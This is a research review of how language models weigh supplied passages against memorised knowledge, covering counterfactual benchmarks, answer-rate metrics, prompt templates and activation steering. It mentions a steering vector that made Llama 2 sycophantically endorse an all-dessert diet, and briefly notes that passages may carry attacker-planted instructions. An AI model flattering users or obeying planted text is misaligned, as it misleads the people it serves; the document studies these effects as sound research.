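# Prompting and activation steering as ways to make language models use the context they are given

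## How a model can ignore its context, and two ways to change that

A language model that answers questions about a document can draw on both the document and what it learned in training. The two usually agree, and then it doesn't matter which one produced the answer. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where they disagree. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with training data from before the last months of 2021, received a short passage describing Elon Musk as Twitter's owner and chief executive, followed by a question asking who the company's chief executive was. The model answered Jack Dorsey, who still ran Twitter when the training data ended.

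The context is the text that a user or program supplies in the prompt. A model's parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it can answer without that text. "Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A knowledge conflict occurs when context and memory give different answers to the same question. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) formalized this situation. Context faithfulness means answering according to the context, even when it contradicts memory.

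Retrieval-augmented generation depends on this last property. A search component fetches documents and places them in the prompt, and the language model writes an answer from them. The documents can supply facts that the model never learned or that have changed since it was trained. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. A model trained before Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final names Argentina as world champions, and adding one sentence to the prompt should be enough to correct the answer. If the model answers from memory instead, retrieving the right document doesn't help, and anyone who checks the cited document will find that it contradicts the answer.

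However, a model should sometimes rely on its memory over the passage, which may contain misinformation or instructions that an attacker has planted. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a reader who gives a model a newspaper opinion piece and asks first for its main argument, then for criticisms of that argument. The first answer should come from the article, but the second should draw more on what the model already knows, because the article may present a disputed conclusion as settled. Most experiments on context faithfulness assume that the model should follow the passage and measure whether it does, so a method that scores well on them may still do harm when the passage is wrong or irrelevant.

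### Why researchers plant false facts

Outdated facts are awkward to test with because a tester has to find ones that changed after every model in the comparison was trained, and each new generation of models makes some of those facts unusable. Researchers therefore usually take a fact that the model already knows and give the model a counterfactual passage, which states something false instead. As Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, the two possible answers are then distinct and known in advance, so a tester can count how often the model gives each one.

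The most common way to make such passages is entity substitution, which Longpre and colleagues automated. Their program finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and replaces every mention of that answer in the question's passage with another entity. In the standard version, the new entity is of the same type and is drawn at random from the dataset's other answers. For example, the program replaced Germany with Taiwan in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917. Given the altered passage, a faithful model should answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

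Longpre and colleagues applied the method to Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries with passages that answer them. Later papers, including *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025), use the resulting dataset, which they call NQ-Swap. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) also uses the method, drawing its replacements from a bank of 76,953 entities.

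Substitution damages some passages. Human annotators recruited by Longpre and colleagues judged 84% of the sampled same-type replacements grammatical, compared with 98% of the untouched originals. When asked to mark the words that answered the question, they chose the substituted answer in 82% of cases, and the right answer in 91% of cases when the passage was unaltered. Models should therefore probably not be expected to score perfectly on this material, since the human annotators did not either.

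A sound test also needs evidence that the model remembered an answer for the context to override. Longpre and colleagues, and later Zhou and colleagues, therefore kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the substitution. Fouilhé and colleagues, who tested 31 models on several kinds of fact, found results that show why this matters. When the prompt named a false author for a book, some small models almost never gave the correct one. But the smaller Pythia models and the GPT-2 family could not name the correct author without the false statement either, so their results are not evidence of faithfulness to the prompt.

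### Counting the answers

Three measures recur in this literature. The context-answer rate, p_s, is the share of responses that give the answer stated in the context (the s stands for "substitute"). The memory-answer rate, p_o, is the share that give the model's original, remembered answer. The third combines them:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Longpre and colleagues call M_R the memorization ratio. Zhou and colleagues interpret it as a measure of the model's reluctance to update its answer, and "reluctance ratio" is the clearer name. A lower value means the model uses the answer in the context more often.

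Suppose a model gives 100 responses. Sixty give the context's answer, 20 give the remembered one, and 20 name a third entity or decline to answer. Then p_s is 0.60, p_o is 0.20, and M_R is 20 divided by 80, or 0.25. Suppose a second model gives 30 context answers, 10 remembered ones and 60 of neither kind. Its M_R is 10 divided by 40, again 0.25, although it gives the context's answer half as often. The ratio leaves out every response that matches neither answer, so it should be reported with p_s. Longpre and colleagues found that altered passages often led their models to give a third answer, usually a wrong one, even on questions they had answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

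The problem persists in later models. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on simple questions with counterfactual passages. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, gave the context's answer in 61.5% of cases and the remembered one in 25.6%, an M_R of about 29%. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o gave the context's answer in only 12.1% of cases and the remembered one in 56.7%, an M_R above 82%. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested an explicit instruction to stay faithful to the supplied text on fifteen models, and only five exceeded 93% faithfulness.

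It is less certain that size itself makes a model more reluctant. Longpre and colleagues found that M_R rose with size in a family of models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Fouilhé and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory, with large differences between model families. But Zhou and colleagues report that larger models update their answers more readily. Small models' lack of knowledge cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Longpre and colleagues also removed the questions that each model could not answer.

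All these figures depend on how the tester decides which answer a response gives. The simplest method, which many studies use, is to search the response for the text of each answer. This is unreliable because a model can mention the context's answer while rejecting it. Ho and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage attributing the program Adobe Illustrator to the BBC. The model replied that Adobe develops it, "not the British Broadcasting Corporation". A text search finds the BBC's name in that reply and wrongly counts it as following the context.

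Suppose that ten of the 20 memory answers in the invented set above have this form. A text search then gives a p_s of 0.70 instead of 0.60, and M_R falls from 0.25 to 0.22 even though the model is the same. In the extreme case, a model that rejects the passage by name in all 100 responses scores 1.0 on both rates and 0.5 on M_R.

Ho and colleagues measured this error on passages that each of three models resisted, so the true rate of context answers was zero. A text search still counted 97.6% of Llama's responses, 71.3% of Mistral's and 73.9% of Gemma's as giving the context's answer. Passages selected for resistance are the worst case, and the error on an ordinary test set will be smaller. Bi and colleagues reduce it with a stricter rule that counts a response towards the context only if it neither negates the context's answer nor contains the original one. Ho and colleagues had another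 language model read every answer in full, and its labels matched one author's on more than 99% of a sample of 642.

Even careful readers must decide how to score a response that states the passage's claim and then adds that it is untrue in reality. Ho and colleagues count such responses as failures, whereas *Emergent Unfaithfulness* accepts them as faithful if the disclaimer is separate from the restated claim. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the measure has the same name.

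### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so the vector at any point is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a score for every possible next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations.

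Within a layer, two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens: as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it, each head reads from the current and earlier positions, weights some of them more heavily than others, and writes what it gathers into the stream at the current position. A feed-forward block then works on each token separately. In outline:

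vector after the layer = vector before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

In the Twitter example, "Musk" appears in the passage, and only attention heads can carry it forward to the point where the answer begins. "Dorsey" appears nowhere in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's parameters. Minder and colleagues argue that a model able to follow either source on request must at least extract an answer from memory, extract one from the context, and choose which to give. A rewritten prompt can influence that last step only through the words the model reads, whereas activation steering acts directly on the residual stream.

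### The steering recipe

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out the version that most later work follows. It starts from two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and averages the differences:

v = average of (activation on the positive prompt − activation on the negative prompt)

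The result, v, is the steering vector. While the model writes its answer, the researcher multiplies v by a chosen number m, the steering strength, and adds the product to the residual stream at that layer for each token after the prompt:

new activation = old activation + m × v

An example with two-number activations shows why averaging matters. If the first pair of prompts gives (3, 1) and (1, 0), the difference is (2, 1). If the second gives (2, 0) and (0, 1), the difference is (2, −1). The average of the two differences is (2, 0), which keeps what the pairs have in common and cancels what is specific to each. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarizes an earlier method, Activation Addition, which uses a single pair and so cannot average out this noise.

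Panickssery and colleagues built one of their vectors for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. They told Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked what it thought. With the vector added at layer 13, the model called this a great idea at a strength of 2 and recommended a balanced diet at a strength of −2. A vector for context faithfulness needs a different contrast. *ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares prompts that contain a passage and an instruction to use it with prompts that contain only the question.

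The recipe does not specify the layer or the strength. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying all of them on 50 held-out questions, and the effect was largest somewhat before the middle of the network. Larger multipliers degraded the text, which limits the strength. The effect also varied by behaviour. On multiple-choice tests of Llama 2 13B, the vector for corrigibility (acceptance of correction and modification by developers) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. A system prompt asking for the same behaviour raised it to 0.79, and the two together raised it to 0.93. The sycophancy vector did not raise the score on the same kind of test, which went from 0.63 to 0.60.

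### What each way requires

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods by whether they change the input (prompting), the activations (steering) or the model's weights (fine-tuning). In practice, prompting and steering differ in the access they require. Anyone who can send text to a model can reword a prompt, including a customer of a commercial service. Steering requires reading and altering activations while the model runs, which in practice means having the weights or being the company that operates the model. Steering studies of context faithfulness have therefore used open-weight models, many of them with seven to nine billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

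But steering has some advantages over prompting. An operator can raise or lower its strength, or set it to zero, by changing one number. A prompt has no such setting, and small differences in phrasing can change its effect. Steering also takes little compute to set up. Panickssery and colleagues produced a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. However, Ostermann and colleagues warn that models often encode several concepts in overlapping directions, so a vector meant for one behaviour can disturb others.

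The experiments repeatedly use two other methods as baselines. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the desired behaviour. Bi and colleagues, for example, use pairs of responses in which one follows the passage and the other repeats the fact the model learned earlier. Contrastive decoding runs the model with and without the context at each step and favours the next tokens that the context makes more likely.

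## Presenting the passage as someone's opinion

Many later studies take their prompting baseline from Zhou and colleagues, who tested how far wording alone could make a model follow its context. They compared five templates, each a fixed wording with slots for a passage and a question. One of their test items shows how the templates differ. Lady Gaga headlined the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2017, but the altered passage says the headliner was a performer called Bosco.

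| Template | Opening instruction | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | as it stands | Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? |
| Attributed | none | as it stands | Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51 based on the given text? |
| Instruction-based | Read the given information and answer the corresponding question. | as it stands | as in the base template |
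| Opinion-based | none | Bob said, "…" | Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51 in Bob's opinion? |
| Opinion plus instruction | as in the instruction-based template | Bob said, "…" | as in the opinion-based template |

A model can answer the base question from its memory of who performed, without reading the passage. Bob is an invented narrator, so the model has no memory of what he thinks. Zhou and colleagues argue that it therefore has to look for the answer to the opinion question in the passage.

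The opinion template may also work for another reason, which the comparison of templates can't separate from the first. "Lady Gaga performed" and "Bob thinks Bosco performed" can both be true. When asked who Bob thinks performed, a model trained to be truthful can therefore answer "Bosco" without asserting anything false. The answer then reports what a source states, which is enough for someone who wants a summary but may mislead someone who wants to know who performed.

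### Results without worked examples

Zhou and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B on two tasks. The reading comprehension task used Natural Questions passages altered by entity substitution. The relation extraction task gave the model a sentence that mentions two entities and had it choose the relation between them from a list. To create a conflict, they moved a pair of names into a sentence that expresses a different relation. If the original sentence said that a person founded a company, the new one might say only that the person worked there. A faithful model should choose the new relation.

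These are the results for text-davinci-003 in the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contains no worked examples. All figures are percentages.

| Template | Reading: p_s | Reading: p_o | Reading: M_R | Relations: p_s | Relations: p_o | Relations: M_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.0 | 32.1 | 35 | 73.9 | 21.5 | 23 |
| Attributed | 71.9 | 14.4 | 17 | 72.4 | 23.6 | 25 |
| Instruction-based | 74.2 | 16.0 | 18 | 75.8 | 15.6 | 17 |
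| Opinion-based | 79.4 | 9.8 | 11 | 76.0 | 12.9 | 15 |
| Opinion plus instruction | 79.1 | 7.9 | 9 | 78.1 | 12.0 | 13 |

In reading comprehension, the opinion template raised the context-answer rate by about 20 points. Adding "based on the given text" to the question raised it by about 13, and the instruction raised it by about 15, so any wording that directs the model to the passage seems to produce much of the gain. Adding the instruction to the opinion template reduced memory answers further but did not increase context answers. At least 13% of responses to the combined template matched neither answer, compared with at least 9% for the base template, and M_R excludes these responses.

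The gains in relation extraction were much smaller. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the attributed template did slightly worse than the base template on all three measures, which contradicts their statement that every template improved on the base.

Llama 2 showed a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Its context-answer rate was 50.8% with the base template, 66.2% with the attributed one and 77.8% with the combined one, while M_R fell from 44.6% to 26.4% and then to 15.1%.

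### Worked examples that contradict memory

A few-shot prompt places worked examples, called demonstrations, before the test question. Each has a passage, a question and the correct answer, and the model infers from them how to respond. In an ordinary demonstration the passage is true, so its answer also agrees with the model's memory. The model could produce that answer without using the passage, so the demonstration gives it no reason to prefer the passage over its memory.

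A counterfactual demonstration pairs an altered passage with the answer that matches it. If the altered passage describes the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, the demonstration gives "Taiwan" as the correct answer, which a model could get only by reading the passage.

With the base template and no demonstrations, text-davinci-003 gave the context's answer in 59.0% of reading comprehension cases and the answer from its memory in 32.1%. Ordinary demonstrations lowered the share of answers from the context to 43.3% and raised the share from memory to 49.4%. Counterfactual demonstrations raised the share from the context to 86.9% and cut the share from memory to 6.5%.

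The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of template. With ordinary demonstrations, even the combined template reached a context-answer rate of only 64.7%. With counterfactual ones, all five templates scored between 86% and 91%, and the instruction-based template was marginally below the base. The best result came from the combined template with counterfactual demonstrations: 90.9% context answers, 2.8% memory answers and an M_R of 3%. On relation extraction, Llama 2's M_R fell from 81.6% with the base template to 15.5% at its lowest. (Zhou and colleagues put this fall at 57.3 points in their text, but the figures in their table differ by 66.1.)

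These gains may overstate how much demonstrations would help an ordinary application. The examples contain the same kind of alteration as the test questions, so the model sees it several times before being tested on it. An operator with real documents would have to write false examples, which would in effect teach the model to accept whatever a passage states.

### Passages that lack the answer

A retrieved passage can also fail to answer the question, in which case a faithful model should abstain. Zhou and colleagues ran a separate test of this on RealTime QA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about recent news, with retrieved articles that sometimes lack the answer. They included "I don't know" among the choices and counted it as correct when the article didn't contain the answer. They scored answerable and unanswerable questions separately, because a model that always abstained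 would get every unanswerable question right.

The combined template raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on the unanswerable questions. But it lowered Llama 2's accuracy on the answerable questions from 56.5% to 43.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Some of that loss probably came from the model abstaining when the article did contain the answer, which is also a failure to use the context.

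### Larger and newer models

Zhou and colleagues' finding that larger models update more readily comes from comparing four OpenAI models, from smallest to largest: ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The combined template did best across the sizes. However, the models differed in version as well as size. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, includes two earlier versions of davinci, so the davinci model in the comparison was the third version, while the smaller models were first versions. Changes in training between versions could account for some of the trend, and may be one reason it runs against the findings of Longpre and colleagues.

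OpenAI shut down the four sizes of its model on 4 January 2024, and Meta has long since replaced Llama 2. The 2023 scores are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how a current model would respond to the same templates.

Bi and colleagues reran the attributed and combined templates on somewhat newer models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B), with more mixed results. On altered Natural Questions passages, the combined template raised the context-answer rate from 55–61% to 85–87%. But many responses counted towards both the context-answer and memory-answer rates. With the attributed template, 86.3% of Llama 3's responses contained the passage's answer and 55.9% contained the remembered one. These add up to 142%, so at least 42% of its responses contained both.

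Bi and colleagues used a stricter count on ConFiQA, their own benchmark of counterfactual passages. On its simplest questions, the combined template raised the context-answer rate from 24.0% to 58.0% for Qwen2 and from 39.3% to 60.3% for Mistral, but lowered it from 35.8% to 32.7% for Llama 3. Llama 3's M_R still improved, from 55.3% to 48.2%, because its memory answers fell even more. The attributed template lowered Llama 3's context-answer rate to 25.7% and also worsened its M_R.

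Labelling the parts of a prompt can work about as well as presenting the passage as someone's opinion. *SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B on two sets of commonsense questions with misleading, machine-written passages. On the first set, the model gave the passage's answer in 57.3% of cases with the unmodified prompt, 68.9% with the labels "Context" and "Question" added to its two parts, and 68.1% with the opinion prompt. On the second set, the figures were 39.9%, 51.7% and 52.5% respectively.

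*FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports small effects for the combined template on three models and four datasets, from a loss of about one point to a gain of about eight. For Qwen2.5 7B, the shorter attributed template did better than the combined one on all four datasets. When passages did not contradict what Llama 3.1 8B had memorized, the combined template changed its accuracy from 84% to 83% on one dataset and from 95.2% to 96% on another. Presenting the passage as an opinion therefore seems to do little harm when there is no conflict. Anand and colleagues later compared the combined template with a steering vector on Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

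### Questions outside the knowledge base

Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) tested the opinion frame in a setting closer to a working chatbot. Their paper, *Know Or Not*, describes a software library for checking whether a chatbot abstains when its knowledge base has no answer. Their method turns source documents into question-and-answer pairs and filters out similar ones, so that only one pair should answer each question. It then removes that pair and asks the model the question. The remaining pairs should not answer it, so the model should decline.

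The test set, PolicyBench, has 331 questions about Singapore's immigration services, pension system, health insurance and driving rules. Foo and colleagues asked GPT-4o these questions with three system prompts. In the basic prompt, they ask the model to cite a numbered fact from the context, or to reply "no citation" if none is relevant. In the conservative prompt, they tell it to rely strictly on the context, forbid outside knowledge and ask for "I don't know" when the context has no clear answer. In the opinion prompt, they describe the context as facts about what someone believes and ask the model to respond as that person would.

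The model received either all the remaining pairs or five retrieved by a search. The search selected pairs similar to either the question or hypothetical answers that a model had written. The table gives the percentage of questions on which GPT-4o abstained.

| Prompt | All remaining pairs | Five pairs, searched by question | Five pairs, searched by hypothetical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 26.6 | 40.2 | 39.0 |
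| Conservative | 49.2 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Opinion | 32.0 | 38.4 | 39.3 |

The opinion prompt produced 18 more abstentions than the basic prompt when the model had all the remaining pairs, six fewer with the question search, and one more with the search by hypothetical answers. The conservative prompt produced at least 68 more than the basic prompt in every condition. Foo and colleagues also mention a 47.1% abstention rate for the opinion prompt with no context, but their description of the experiment rules out that condition and their results table has no entry for it.

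Errors in detecting abstentions are unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-4.1, which did the labelling, disagreed with the human labels on only four of 338 responses. When GPT-4o answered instead of abstaining under the opinion prompt, only 25–28% of its answers were even partly correct, depending on the search method.

The opinion prompt did worst relative to the basic prompt on health insurance. With five pairs searched by question, GPT-4o abstained on 58.6% of the health insurance questions under the opinion prompt and 72.4% under the basic prompt. The set has only 29 questions, so this is a difference of four, but the opinion prompt also led to fewer abstentions on this set in the other two conditions.

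Zhou and colleagues' 2023 template asked for Bob's opinion, while Foo and colleagues asked the model to answer in the person's place, which may have encouraged it to make up views for that person. However, they also told the model not to add beliefs beyond those in the context, and to say it didn't know if it found no relevant opinion. If a model could not answer questions about someone's opinion from memory alone, removing the relevant statement should have stopped GPT-4o from answering, but it still answered more than 60% of the questions.

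## Experiments that change only the wording of the prompt

The opinion templates change both the wording of a prompt and its question, so either change could explain a different answer.

A model's answer should change when a prompt asks for the model's own knowledge instead of a document's claim, but not when the prompt only rephrases the same request. In practice both changes can have large effects, although most of the evidence on rephrasing comes from tasks other than answering from a document.

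### Asking for the document or for the model's own knowledge

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave five models the same 100 questions with the same false one-sentence documents, and changed only the instruction. One question asks who directed the film *Supercock*. The director was Gus Trikonis, but the document names David Nutter. One instruction tells the model to answer only from the document and use no prior knowledge. The other tells it to use its own knowledge and warns that the document may contain errors.

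When the prompt told them to use the document, all five models gave the document's answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they still gave the document's answer between 6% and 71% of the time. These published rates leave out responses that match neither the document nor the remembered answer. Jeripity Venkata also gives rates that include every response, separately for obscure, middling and well-known facts, and the full counts can be calculated from those.

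| Model | Document's answer, document instruction (%) | Document's answer, own-knowledge instruction (%) | Own-knowledge instruction, all 100 responses: document / memory / neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 6.1 | 5 / 77 / 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 7.6 | 5 / 61 / 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 11.8 | 6 / 45 / 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 50.6 | 41 / 40 / 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 70.8 | 63 / 26 / 11 |

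When told to ignore the document, the three closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly did so, but the two open-weight models often repeated it anyway. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the closed models' training has made them better at following instructions of either kind. With only five models, though, the effect of openness is hard to separate from the effects of age and general ability, and both open models are older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

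Another possible explanation is that the open models could answer fewer of the questions on their own and so relied on the document. On a larger set of 450 questions without any document, DeepSeek answered 39.6% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 62.0%. But Gemini answered slightly fewer correctly than Llama (46.2% against 49.1%) and still repeated the document far less often, so this can't explain the whole gap. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which used a text search and so may have counted some rejections of the document's claim as acceptance.

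Under the own-knowledge instruction, Llama and DeepSeek also gave the document's answer more often when the subject was less well known. Llama did so for 56% of the most obscure subjects and 27% of the best known, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and DeepSeek did so for 76% and 39%.

The low rates for the closed models probably overstate how well such an instruction protects against a believable error. Jeripity Venkata drew the false answers at random from the same category as the true ones, and some are absurd. One document names an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used passages that supported a realistic alternative answer. They told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and choose an answer from its own belief. The model chose its original answer in 89.2% of cases when the passage agreed with that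 answer, in 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it, and in only 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it.

### When the model has already answered

A prompt can also make a model rely more on its memory without telling it which source to use. Jeripity Venkata first gave the models only a false sentence followed by a question. A second version began by telling the model what it had answered earlier ("You said…"). In a third, the model's earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. The table shows the percentage of the 450 questions on which each model gave the answer in the false sentence.

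| Model | False sentence and question | "You said…" in the same message | Model's own earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 kept their answers more often when they had given them in a previous turn. Their acceptance of the false sentence fell more for well-known facts. In the two-turn version, Claude accepted it for 95.3% of the obscure subjects and 71.7% of the well-known ones. Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said made almost no difference. Jeripity Venkata thinks the closed models treat such a statement as information from the user rather than as their own commitment.

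However, only the two-turn version contains the sentence "New source disagrees", which points out the conflict and may by itself have made the models more cautious. DeepSeek's large drop is also partly due to responses that matched neither answer, which made up 25.5% of its responses in this version, compared with at most 5.9% for the other models. The result is still relevant to chatbots that answer a question from memory and retrieve a document only when the user challenges them.

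Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies of knowledge conflicts disagree because they mixed different situations. Some gave the model only a document, others set the document against an answer the model had already produced, and in others the task specified which source to use. This accounts less well for disagreements between studies of the same situation. In two document-only studies that Jeripity Venkata summarizes, Longpre and colleagues' models kept their remembered answers about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues' models followed fluently written false passages about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to entity substitution, which leaves details in the passage that still fit the original answer. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata's own experiments do not test the explanation because their documents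 were all short assertive sentences.

### Strict and loose instructions

An instruction can also set a degree of reliance between the two extremes. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) compared three such prompts on GPT-4. The strict prompt told the model to adhere absolutely to the context and not rely on previous knowledge. The standard prompt, based on templates from popular retrieval software, asked it to use the retrieved context. The loose prompt asked it to consider the context but use "reasonable judgment" based on what it knew about the subject.

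They then plotted how often GPT-4 preferred the document against the probability it had given its own answer when no document was present. Under the loose prompt, GPT-4 preferred the document less often than under the strict one, and its preference fell more steeply as that probability rose. They give only the graph, without exact rates, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The steeper fall means that a loose instruction leads the model to keep more of the answers it is confident about and take the rest from the document, rather than reducing its reliance on the document by a fixed amount. This would help when documents contain errors. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given the standard prompt, adopted a document's wrong answer in 60.8% of the cases where its own answer had been right. But a loose instruction would do harm when the model is confident of a fact that has since changed.

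### What a strict instruction costs when there are no facts

Strict wording also has a drawback when a search returns nothing useful. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, measured this drawback with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Sungkyunkwan University – country – South Korea". Canedo tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 125 questions, normally with 50 triples in the prompt.

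The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (P), the share of the response's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A four-word response that contains both words of a two-word answer has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

In one condition, Canedo replaced the triples with a statement that no facts were available. The models' average F1 was 0.035 when the prompt told them to answer using only the provided facts, and 0.299 when it simply asked them to answer to the best of their knowledge. Canedo calls the second prompt "permissive", but it differs from the permissive prompt in the other experiments, which asks the model to combine supplied information with what it knows.

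The score of 0.035 is a success by the standard of context faithfulness. The models were allowed to use only the supplied facts, there were none, and they almost never gave a correct answer from memory. This is a worse result for a user who would have preferred an answer from memory to no answer.

The instruction can also spoil an experiment on whether retrieved facts help. Such an experiment compares accuracy with and without the facts. It seems natural to drop "use only the provided facts" from the second prompt, since it contains no facts to use, and Canedo originally ran the comparison this way. These are the results for questions whose database query uses four relations:

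| Facts in the prompt | Instruction | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Use only the provided facts | 0.208 |
| No | Answer to the best of your knowledge | 0.545 |
| No | Use only the provided facts | 0.061 |

With the strict instruction to ignore memory in both conditions, supplying facts raises F1 by 0.147. In the original comparison, F1 was 0.208 with facts and 0.545 without them, but only the models with facts were told to ignore their memory. The difference of 0.34 therefore combines the effect of the facts with the effect of the instruction. Canedo retracted the finding that graph facts hurt performance on harder questions.

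The corrected figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 questions and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.109. The gains for questions with one, two and three relations were 0.809, 0.521 and 0.268, all statistically significant.

Matching the prompts also limits the experiment to measuring how much the facts add when the model is allowed to use nothing else. An operator whose chatbot may also answer from memory needs to know how much the facts add under a permissive prompt. Canedo did not test that prompt without the facts, so the experiment cannot show this.

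Canedo also could not determine how the strict instruction affects F1 when the right facts are present. The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", while the permissive prompt allowed free text, which the scoring program's main method often failed to read. The strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 when a backup method was switched on, but to raise it by 0.039 when the backup was off. Both differences were statistically significant, so collecting more responses would not resolve the conflict. Both prompts need to specify the same response format.

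### Repeating or explaining the passage

Operators can also try to make a model follow a passage by adding to the passage and leaving the instruction unchanged. Sun and colleagues established which of several documented answers each model favored, then supplied a passage that supported a different one. They added an explanation of why the passage's answer was right and the model's was wrong. To control for length, they also repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation.

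Explanations generally raised accuracy when models had to answer from the passage and lowered it when they had to answer from memory. For Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba, an explanation raised accuracy on the passage task from 70.2% to 85.5% and lowered accuracy on the memory task from 25.7% to 4.1%. OLMo2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, was an exception, doing slightly worse on the passage task with an explanation (47.2%) than without one (48.9%).

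Repetition worked about as well as explanation on the passage task, and sometimes better, even though it added no information. Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that repetition harms tasks that depend on memory, but in their detailed results they describe this harm as limited and attribute the stronger distraction to explanations. If an operator trusts the passage, repeating it is therefore easier and probably safer than writing an argument for it.

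Repetition is riskier when the prompt contains passages that disagree. In tasks where the model should have reported both answers, repetition reduced total errors, but when the model still erred, it tended to give whichever answer appeared more often. A search that returns several copies of the same mistaken page could unintentionally have this effect.

### Different words for the same requirement

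Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested rephrasing with requirements that a program can check exactly. One requirement was to use a given keyword exactly once, and another was to answer in 8 to 12 words. They worded each of these as a positive instruction, as a prohibition on doing otherwise, and as an instruction to avoid doing otherwise. They used 100 short factual tasks and collected three responses from each model for each wording. The table gives the percentage of responses that complied.

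| Model | Keyword: positive | Keyword: prohibition | Keyword: avoid | Range: positive | Range: prohibition | Range: avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 49.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3 | 12.3 | 9.3 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.7 | 79.7 | 38.3 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 73.7 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 92.0 | 90.3 | 89.0 |
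| Mistral Small | 62.3 | 29.7 | 8.3 | 76.7 | 77.7 | 64.7 |
| All six | 77.4 | 55.3 | 44.3 | 89.4 | 85.8 | 80.6 |

The keyword results differed by 33 points between the best and worst wording. In most failures, the response never used the keyword. With a seventh model included, the share of such responses rose from 22.8% under the positive wording to 58.9% under "avoid". Perhaps the models applied "avoid" to the keyword itself, but the experiment can't confirm this.

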